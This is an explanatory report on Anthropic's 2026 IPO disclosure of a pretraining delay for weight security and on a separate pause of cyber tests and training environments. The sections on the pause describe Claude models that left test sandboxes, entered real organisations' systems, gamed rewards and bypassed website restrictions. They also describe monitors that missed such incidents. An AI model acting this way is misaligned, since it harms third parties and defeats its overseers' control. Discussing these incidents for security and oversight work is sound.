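# The frontier training delay disclosed in Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing

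## Anthropic's public offering and how a frontier model is trained

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. It disclosed in the filing that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) by more than a month to better protect the model against theft. *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (Radar Digital, 2026), published the same day, called this a delay. That term is more accurate than "halt", since no press report of the filing mentions a run that Anthropic had already begun and then stopped.

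### The offering and its documents

A company must register an offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, before selling shares to the public in the United States, unless it qualifies for an exemption. Companies usually register on Form S-1. According to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), a registration statement has two parts. Part I is the prospectus, the legal selling document, which covers the company's business, financial condition, management and risks. The company must deliver it to everyone who buys the shares or is offered them. Part II holds exhibits and other information that the company files with the SEC but need not send to investors. Because the prospectus makes up most of an S-1, journalists often use the two names interchangeably, as *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan,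 2026) does.

A risk factor is a passage in the prospectus in which the company warns investors of something that could harm the business or the value of its shares. The federal regulation in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* requires a company to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky, and to explain concisely, in plain English, how each one affects the company or its shares. Warnings that could apply to any company must go at the end, under a separate heading.

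Risk factors mostly concern the future, and Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks*, a law firm's notes on annual reports, advises companies to describe them as management's beliefs about what might happen, without factual assertions about past events. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), reported one warning that fits this description, that safety measures may slow Anthropic's gains in capability compared with competitors. But Anthropic also told investors that it had already delayed a training run by more than a month. That is a statement of fact about its own conduct, and a company is more accountable for such a statement than for a forecast that turns out wrong.

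The SEC has not necessarily checked the fact. The SEC's *Investing in an IPO*, a staff guide for investors (an IPO is an initial public offering), explains that staff review a registration statement for disclosures that seem to break the rules or lack explanation or clarity. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and their review does not guarantee that the company's account is complete or accurate. The company and the others who prepare the documents are responsible for that. When staff have no further comments, the SEC declares the statement effective and the sale can go ahead. The staff's comment letters become public at least 20 business days later, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the staff asked about the delay.

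The offering took a little under six months from first draft to first trade. Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 1 June 2026 and announced it that day (Anthropic, 2026). Confidential submission let the SEC start its review before the public could read the document. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October, with the number of shares and the price still blank, and Amendment No. 1 on 2 November. Rijo (2026) writes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts. This one updated the accounts and also added to the risk factors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. On 18 November the SEC declared the statement effective and Anthropic priced the shares at $83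 each (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

"The filing" can mean different versions of the document. Articles from 26 October are based on the original S-1, while the EconoTimes report on the delay appeared on 19 November, after three amendments. The SEC guide advises investors to check that they have the latest version, because a company may revise its prospectus at any point in the process.

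Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic describes that purpose on the cover of the S-1 as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

### From data to release

Large developers of language models all follow roughly the same order of work, although the stages overlap in practice.

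Before the main training run, engineers collect text, computer code and other material, remove duplicates and junk, and cut what remains into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Other teams prepare the computing cluster, which consists of thousands of specialised chips wired together to share one calculation, and the software that spreads the model across them and recovers when a chip fails. Researchers also train small trial models to choose settings and forecast how the large one will perform. A good deal of security work is also best done at this stage, because it is easier to decide who may log in to a cluster, and what data may leave it, before it holds a valuable model. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

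Then comes pretraining. The network starts with random numbers for its weights, the adjustable quantities that determine what it computes. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. For a text of T tokens, the average error, or loss, is

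L(w) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

where w stands for all the weights together, xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over every position in the text. The loss is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that really occurred. The program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose or fell slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest version of the method the update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step and ∇L(w) is the list of those calculated changes. The cluster repeats this over an immense quantity of text. Frontier training can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, as Anthropic told investors in the passage that EconoTimes reported. On that scale a delay of more than a month is not small; some entire training runs may be no longer.

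Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, programming and the world, but is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions like it. It has not yet been trained to follow instructions reliably or to refuse dangerous requests.

The model learns those habits in later training. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate by much the same next-token method. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and either an automatic grader, a person or another model scores the results. For example, the model might edit a faulty program and earn a reward if the program then passes its tests. The training program adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. Each simulated task, together with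 its scoring, is called a reinforcement learning environment. A developer may use a great many environments, and because they are largely separable, it can switch off the risky ones and continue training with the rest.

Evaluation means running the model to find out what it can do, such as solve mathematics problems or break into computers, and how it behaves, such as whether it is honest or willing to help with a crime. Developers test partly trained versions during training and test most thoroughly near the end. The tests themselves can be risky. Anthropic reported in the same S-1 that some Claude models had got into outside computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after which it suspended some of these tests and some reinforcement learning environments.

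Release is often gradual. In March 2026, Anthropic had a group of early-access customers testing a model more capable than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. A company can also make heavy use of a model without releasing it. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's researchers were using an internal system, "Model 2", to write software and generate training data. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic did not expect to deploy another internal system, "Model 1", widely inside or outside the company.

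### What there is to steal, and when

A thief would want the weights. A large model has many billions of them, stored as files, and anyone who copies those files and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission, monitoring or filters. Customers of a company like Anthropic never receive the weights; they send requests to machines the company controls and get back only the output.

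During preparation, the new model has no weights yet. When pretraining starts, the weights are random numbers and useless. The cluster periodically saves copies of them, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as good as the finished base model. Each later round of training produces another set of weights. Evaluation and release do not change the weights but may put copies on more machines, which the security team must then protect.

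A stolen base model would be valuable even though it is unfinished, because a capable thief could do the later training and leave out the part that teaches the model to refuse. Anthropic treats protecting model weights as an ongoing problem, and devoted an appendix to it in its first risk report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on safeguards for increasingly capable models.

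This helps explain why a company worried about theft might delay pretraining in particular. If it trains a new model first and delays only the release, the model's valuable weights are held behind weaker defences until the stronger ones are ready. Finishing the stronger defences before the run starts avoids this. However, the weights of existing models, along with the code and methods for making new ones, can still be stolen during the delay.

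### Late starts, stopped runs, partial pauses and held releases

News reports use "delay", "pause" and "halt" for four different events, which fall at different points in this sequence.

A developer can postpone the start of a training run. The data and cluster may be ready, but the new model does not exist yet, and the chips can do other work in the meantime. Anthropic announced such a postponement on 30 November 2026, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model to January. EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) that the change did not apply to all of the company's research and development. The delay disclosed in October also reads most naturally as a late start, since "delayed pretraining" would be an odd way to describe a run stopped partway through, though the phrase does not rule that out.

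"Halt" suggests stopping a training run already under way. Engineers routinely do this for short periods when hardware fails or the loss changes unexpectedly, then resume from the last checkpoint with little progress lost. A long stop for safety would be a much bigger step, and it would protect less against theft than a late start, because the partly trained weights would still be in storage and need guarding.

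Pausing one kind of later training is narrower than either. Anthropic did this when it suspended some reinforcement learning environments after the cybersecurity incidents. The Axios headline *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) is accurate if the reader notices the word "some". Axios also pointed out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, its main American rival, was stopping.

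In a delayed release, the developer has trained the model but withholds it from all or most of the public. The weights exist, and staff and selected customers may already be using them. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes one such case, in which the worry was that the model would help people hack into computers.

Coverage of the 30 November announcement shows how easily a delay in starting training can be confused with a delay to a finished model. The summary attached to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the late start of pretraining as a delay of the model's "release". ABC News ran an Associated Press story as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), where "latest" could make a reader think the model already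 exists. SecurityWeek ran the same story as *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), on a page with the shorter title "Anthropic Model Delayed Due to Safety Concerns", which sounds as if a product will arrive late.

A late start to pretraining might delay a model's release, but not necessarily. A developer that begins pretraining five weeks behind schedule can shorten the later training, or use the wait to prepare better and lose less time to faults during the run. Radar Digital reported that Anthropic did not say whether the delay it disclosed in October had changed its launch schedule.

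## What the prospectus says about the delayed training run

Anthropic told investors what kind of model the delayed run was for, roughly how long the delay was, and why it happened. It did not give the model's name or the dates, or say whether the delay postponed any release.

### The disclosure and its gaps

The run was meant to produce a new frontier model, the term Radar Digital used in its report on the original S-1. EconoTimes, writing about the prospectus in November, called it a "new frontier base model". A new base model implies new pretraining, whereas a new version number may not, because developers often make several products from one base model by changing only the later training. If "base" is Anthropic's own word, the company delayed a large run that would start from random weights, rather than an update to an existing Claude model.

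Anthropic said the delay was "more than a month" but gave no exact figure. Five to seven weeks is a natural guess, since most writers would say "two months" once that was accurate, but a longer delay would also fit the phrase.

Radar Digital reported that Anthropic delayed the run because it thought it needed to improve the mechanisms that stop people extracting model weights, and to protect its intellectual property. EconoTimes mentioned only the weights. Intellectual property also covers training code, data and methods, which a competitor could use to build its own models. Neither outlet reported that anyone had stolen weights or tried to, so the delay looks like a precaution, although a company might well not disclose an attempt.

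Anthropic did not say when the delay happened. It must have decided on the delay before 26 October, but the month may not have passed by then, because a company can announce a delay as soon as it changes the schedule. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes a delay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November. The delay disclosed in the prospectus could therefore overlap with that one.

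Earlier drafts of the prospectus could help narrow down the date of the delay. A company that submits drafts confidentially must publish them at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, so Anthropic's first draft, from 1 June, should now be on the SEC's website. If that draft contains the passage about the delay, Anthropic had decided on the delay by June. If the passage first appears in a later version, a later date is more likely, though lawyers also add old facts to new drafts.

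Anthropic also didn't say whether a product came out late. Radar Digital reported a warning that security-related interruptions may delay revenue and harm the company's competitive position, but that general warning doesn't show that this delay had either effect.

Both outlets paraphrased the passage instead of quoting it, so their exact wording may not match the filing's. The original text should be among the risk factors, which begin on page 26 of Anthropic's October S-1 and on page 30 of the amendment filed on 17 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, counted 94 pages of risk factors in a 335-page document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that much of the filing is repeated many times, so the delay may well appear more than once and in different words.

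Anthropic added to its risk factors between October and November and could have reworded the passage then. The two press accounts show no sign of a change in substance. They differ only on the word "base" and on intellectual property, and the journalists could easily have introduced either difference.

EconoTimes reported the delay alongside a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors and affect its revenue growth. The delay probably illustrates that warning. If so, Anthropic presented it to investors mainly as a drawback of being careful, and only secondarily as a sign that its weights were in danger. EconoTimes also reported a related warning that the directors' duties in a public benefit corporation may lower the value of the Class A shares.

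Lawyers have a good reason to put a real example next to a warning like this, because US courts have found that a company can mislead investors by saying that something might happen when it already has. If Anthropic had written only that safety work might slow training, an investor who later learned about the delay could have complained of being misled.

### Who would steal a model

Governments are the most capable model thieves. An intelligence service could use a stolen model in its own hacking operations, give it to a domestic company, or study it to find weaknesses in the version other countries rely on. It would have the chips to run the model and could spend a year recruiting an employee or breaking into a supplier. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that Mythos, its most capable class of models at the time, was "capable enough to be a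 target for well-resourced attackers", but did not name any attackers.

Criminals could sell the weights, demand a ransom, or use the model to write malicious software without being blocked by the developer's filters. But a frontier model is expensive to run even if it's stolen, so most gangs would gain less from one than a state would.

Insiders can skip the hardest part of the theft, getting in. Employees and contractors might steal for money, out of conviction, or because a government is threatening their family. Anthropic has had a mild case of insider misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April 2026, it learned from a tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They worked at data-labelling firms, whose staff write and grade training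 examples, and used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these, an early Mythos model called Mythos Preview, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests.

Nobody took any weights in that case, and Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was running on machines it controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have switched off their copies. The main reason to treat theft of weights differently from most other security failures is that the developer can't undo it by finding out quickly.

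However, a thief who steals a model's files doesn't get the staff who know how to build the next model, and may not get the training methods either. The files also lose value as better models appear. To a first approximation, a rival six months behind the leader gains six months by stealing the leader's newest model, and much less by stealing last year's. So a developer has more reason to worry about the model it is about to train than about most of those it already has.

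Anthropic also described two newer dangers in the August post. Its own models might hack their way out of its systems, and attackers might use its models, or someone else's, to break in. The controls that stop a person from copying weights out of a cluster would also help against an AI agent trying to do the same.

### How the defences work

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, gave an early systematic account of the problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. They listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker each could probably keep out. The first level is meant to stop amateurs, the third criminal groups and ordinary insiders, and the fifth the most capable states, even when they make the theft a top priority. They also recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few well-guarded systems. Much of what Anthropic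 has since described follows this general approach.

One of the more useful defences relies on the fact that weights take up a lot of space. If a model has N weights stored at b bits each, and data can leave the cluster at r bits per second, then copying the model out takes

t = N · b / r

seconds. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so take a trillion weights at 16 bits each as an illustration. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, the copy takes about 27 minutes. If the cluster allows only one megabit per second, it takes about 185 days, which gives the security team a good chance to notice.

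The limit is less effective than that figure suggests. A thief could compress the weights to 4 bits each, losing some quality, and finish in about 46 days, or could use several routes at once. The developer therefore needs to watch outgoing traffic as well as limit it. This is easier on a training cluster than on one that serves customers, because a cluster in the middle of pretraining needs to send very little out, so even modest outbound traffic looks suspicious.

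In May 2025, Anthropic limited outbound bandwidth and began requiring two people to authorise access to weights. In spring 2026, according to the August post, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Engineers list the few connections they need and all other connections are blocked, which is safer than trying to list every destination a thief might use.

Accounts with standing access are also a risk, because they can open the stored weights at any time, whether or not their owners have a reason to. Each one gives a thief another password to steal or another person to bribe. Anthropic reported that it had cut the number of these accounts, including automated ones. A developer can instead grant access for one task and a limited time, and require a second person's approval. A corrupt employee would then need an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without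 reading them.

Some other changes described in the August post would make it harder for an intruder to move around after getting in. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, and Anthropic retired some old configurations and shared services. It also expanded its monitoring of individual machines so staff can see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

A developer can also use hardware to protect the weights, by keeping them encrypted in storage and giving the chips the key only after they prove that they are running approved software. Someone who steals a disk, or an administrator who copies the files, then can't read the data. Anthropic did not include hardware controls of this kind in its August list, but it may still have them. It has also not made clear which defences had to be in place before the delayed run could go ahead.

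### Why do this before pretraining?

Anthropic might have been able to start the run on time and improve security during the first few weeks. Weights from early in a run aren't worth much, so in principle the defences only need to be ready before the model becomes capable.

Tightening network rules, replacing credentials and reinstalling software across the cluster are ordinary maintenance when the cluster is idle. During the run, this work would cause repeated interruptions, because if some of the chips drop out, pretraining may stop until engineers restart it. The work could also introduce faults that take days to find.

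Better defences may also come too late if an intruder is already inside. To be confident that nobody is, engineers might have to rebuild machines from clean copies of their software, which is much easier when the machines aren't in use.

A model's loss falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so the early period when its weights have little value to a thief may be short. Weights from partway through a run can already be useful. If the security work then overran, as large engineering projects often do, Anthropic would have to choose between stopping an expensive run and continuing with weaker protection than it wanted.

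A more mundane explanation is staffing. Anthropic wrote in its August post that researchers had temporarily moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Axios also reported that pretraining researchers had taken on such work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return. Their absence might have delayed a new run even if the cluster had been ready. This is compatible with the reason Anthropic gave investors, but it would make the delay partly a side effect of reassigning staff.

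### When it happened, and to which model

The best guess is that the delay took place in spring 2026, though the evidence is circumstantial. According to the August post, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort in early April to harden the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. By early summer, most of the reassigned teams had met their criteria for returning. A delay of more than a month would fit within that period, and the effort had the same purpose that Anthropic gave for the delay in the S-1.

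Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, also from April, suggests why the company might have wanted better security before training a more capable model. In it, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors created significant safety risks for Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

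Still, Anthropic did not mention a delayed pretraining run in the August post, which is a little surprising because the post was largely about times it had put safety ahead of speed. Amodei also left the delay out in October, when he answered a critic by listing nine safety decisions that had hurt the company commercially. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers all nine, and none is a pretraining delay. Amodei posted the list five days before Anthropic filed the S-1, so he may have been avoiding facts that were not yet public. He may also have thought the delay too small to include, or it may have come too late to belong in a list of past sacrifices.

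A later date is possible too. After the July incidents, in which Claude models entered outside systems during tests, Anthropic wrote that better cybersecurity was even more urgent than it had believed and that it was redoubling its efforts. A run due to start in August or September could have been delayed for that reason.

Two other events from the first half of the year are easy to confuse with the delay. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month, a similar length of time, to find and repair faulty tasks in a later stage of training. Anthropic also delayed the release of its Mythos-class models between February and June while it built stronger cyber safeguards, as Amodei described in the post covered by Constantin (2026) in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. A small group of partners working on cyber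 defence was already using the models.

If the delay happened in the spring, beginning in early April at the soonest and lasting more than a month, pretraining could not have started before about the second week of May. That date is enough to check whether some of the models Anthropic released or described in 2026 could have come from the delayed run.

Anthropic was already putting Mythos Preview through reinforcement learning in February, when the company undid three days of that training because the model had started to game its rewards. After news of the model leaked in March, a spokesperson said the company had finished training it, according to MediaPost. Its pretraining must therefore have ended before the security effort began. The disclosed delay could only concern Mythos Preview if the delay happened much earlier, probably in 2025.

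Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web described as a version of Mythos with added guardrails, does not fit either. Anthropic released it on 9 June, so a run that started in the second week of May would have left about four weeks for pretraining, all later training and safety tests. Mythos 5 has the same timing problem, because it existed by 12 June, when the White House restricted foreigners' access to both models.

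Opus 5 is harder to judge. It was out by late October, when Mowshowitz listed it among the models that users had disliked, but that doesn't show when Anthropic began training it. The word "frontier" in "new frontier base model" counts somewhat against Opus 5, because Anthropic's draft announcement, which leaked in March, described a new tier of models as larger and more intelligent than its Opus line.

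Model 2, the internal system that Anthropic's researchers use to write code, fits the word better. It is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August. There would have been about three months for pretraining and everything after it, including the tests in the risk report, which is tight but might be possible. Anthropic also told Axios that Model 2 was one of many "exploratory versions" it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An exploratory version could be an existing base model with different later training, in which case there was no new pretraining run to delay.

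Anthropic was also considering releasing a model in September to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). A run that began in May or June could plausibly have produced that model by then. But this too could have been an update built on an older base model, and the matching dates are weak evidence because Anthropic trains many models at once. The delayed run may equally have produced a model that only Anthropic's staff have used. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about four months before it made one generally available, so a model finished in the summer could still have been internal when the company filed its S-1.

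## The separate pause of security tests and reinforcement learning environments

Unlike the delayed pretraining run, the pause of some security tests and reinforcement learning environments was already public when Anthropic told investors about it on 26 October. Anthropic had described the pause in its 31 August post, and Axios covered it the next day.

### The four incidents

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can break into computers so that it can choose safeguards for a release. In a typical test, the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine on a practice network. The model runs without the filters that block hacking requests in released products, so it is important to cut the network off from the outside world.

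On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test like this and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. That case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases of similar severity.

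The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all four tests. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published malicious code that 15 real systems then ran, and Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic has notified all the affected parties, and the first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

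Radar Digital reported that the unauthorised sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, gives the same range for the active work in each run. A run includes the time a model spent on its fictional target, so the models probably spent less time inside other people's systems than Radar Digital's wording suggests.

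An incident separate from these four occurred the same summer, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

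### What Anthropic paused, and for how long

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. Its August post described a slightly narrower pause, covering external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and, "briefly", internal ones. Both were running again by 31 August, so neither pause lasted more than 39 days.

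The dates are less clear for reinforcement learning. Anthropic wrote that it had paused higher-risk environments on pre-release models "for several weeks", without saying when the pause began or ended. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, so if the pause began after the review started on 23 July, it lasted at most five and a half weeks for most of the environments. Some high-risk environments were still paused at the end of August, some because Anthropic wanted to review them by hand and others because they needed an updated version of its monitoring software.

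The size of the pause is also unclear. Anthropic wrote that "the majority of RL has resumed", which could mean most of the reinforcement learning it had paused or most of all its reinforcement learning. The second reading would imply a much bigger interruption. The company didn't name the models or say how many environments it had switched off. For comparison, Axios reported that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in.

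The four incidents happened in tests, and Anthropic found nothing comparable in reinforcement learning environments when it searched 481 million transcripts that included them. It still paused training, telling Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and to harden its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which models work. Reinforcement learning can use much the same set-up as a cyber test, with a model using tools in a sandbox, so similar mistakes could occur during training.

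If a model earns a reward for a solution it reached by leaving its sandbox, training also makes it more likely to leave again. Anthropic studied a related problem by training a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic had picked the environments for their flaws, so the experiment is better evidence that flawed environments are dangerous than that they caused the four incidents, though the company suspects they contributed.

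During the April 2026 freeze, which mainly stopped engineers from changing its reinforcement learning environments, Anthropic flagged over 10% of those in use as faulty. The summer pause instead stopped models from training in the riskier environments.

### What had to change before work resumed

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For its internal tests, it added a classifier that monitors a model's actions in real time. If the model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

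Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and searched recent transcripts for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking out of an internal sandbox to reach something off limits outside. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though without compromising any outside system. It was still fixing these when it announced that internal tests had resumed.

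The classifier needed changes before Anthropic could use it in training. If the classifier ends a task and the model earns no reward, training makes the behaviour that led to this less likely. That could teach the model to stay inside its sandbox, but it could also teach it to leave in ways the classifier misses. Anthropic said it had modified the classifier to avoid encouraging evasion, but did not explain how. One option would be to discard flagged attempts instead of scoring them as failures, which should at least weaken the incentive to evade the classifier.

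Outside testers had to accept new rules before they could again run pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should also first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and someone should monitor the real runs live.

Two of the rules directly address what went wrong. Testers must confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another, as happened in at least two of the four incidents. The model should also be told not to use the internet, instead of being told that it has no access. If it is wrongly told that it has no access, it has a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation, but an instruction to stay off the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open.

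### Whether the models tried to escape oversight

Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence of the models deliberately trying to escape human oversight or coordinating with each other. But its view of the incidents had become less favourable since July. At first, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). It thought the models had treated real systems as targets because they believed they were in a simulation.

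By September, Anthropic had decided it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

Much of the evidence for this came from re-running Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered information. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same information without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that an internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that its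 target was real, but that model continued in most of the re-runs.

Anthropic still found no attempt to evade oversight, no hiding of evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This is fairly convincing evidence of what the models did, but little evidence of what they would have done in a properly sealed environment, because the connection was already open and they had nothing to escape from. Anthropic later built simulated tests, including some that a model could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 was more willing than any other model tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. In a simulated version of its own incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

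Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Some of Anthropic's monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Oversight can therefore fail even if the model isn't trying to evade it. Neither result proves an intent to deceive.

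Outside critics mostly questioned the finding's importance, not its accuracy. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued that authorising a model to attack one target does not limit where it goes, and that organisations should assume an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown otherwise. Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, similarly told PBS that nobody should be surprised if an AI that can choose its own methods acts outside the intended scope. If they are right, a model that goes out of scope by mistake needs much the same controls as one that does so deliberately. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* was more suspicious of the company, asking in its headline whether this was a "real worry or marketing".

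The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* was more sympathetic to the models, saying they had believed false information about their environment. But that is close to the July explanation, which Anthropic had just revised.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The company agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, for eight weeks with an option to extend. As of September, Anthropic had not studied the fourth incident as closely as the other three.

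### The October suspension of live internet access

Anthropic took another precaution in October, for different reasons. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, reported that Claude had done things on real websites that it should not have, such as submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered these actions much less severe than the four incidents and thought they had done minimal harm.

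The cases Anthropic described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, form-filling and data collection, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Anthropic had written in September that the misbehaviour in the four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases don't refute that claim because they were milder, but in most of them Claude again worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

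*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. PyTorchKR wrote that this would last until the company had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) described a stronger condition, that the company be able to guarantee control of the agents. The suspension of web access applied to all internal evaluations, not just cybersecurity tests, but evaluations that didn't need the live internet could continue.

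### The delay and the pause compared

The pretraining delay was meant to prevent the theft of a model, while the summer pause was a response to models' own actions. Anthropic wrote in August that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, since they took place in a partner's environment. The dates of the delay are unknown, so it could have overlapped with the pause.

| | Delayed pretraining run | Paused tests and environments |
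|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | Pretraining, probably before the run began | Cybersecurity evaluations and reinforcement learning on pre-release models |
| Trigger | No known incident | Claude models entering outside systems, which Anthropic discovered in July 2026 |
| Stated reason | To protect model weights and intellectual property better | To add real-time monitoring and harden sandboxes |
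| Length | More than a month | Evaluations: 39 days at most. Higher-risk environments: "several weeks", with some still paused on 31 August |
| What is unknown | The model, the dates and any effect on a release | Which models and environments, how much training stopped, and when the last environments restarted |

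## How the press reported the disclosure

Most headlines about the filing focused on Anthropic's finances, the dangers of AI, or both. Radar Digital mentioned the delayed training run in its headline on the day of the filing. Hindustan Times did the same, though less accurately, in *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). EconoTimes ran a headline about the delay alone on 19 November, 24 days after the filing.

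### What the headlines were about

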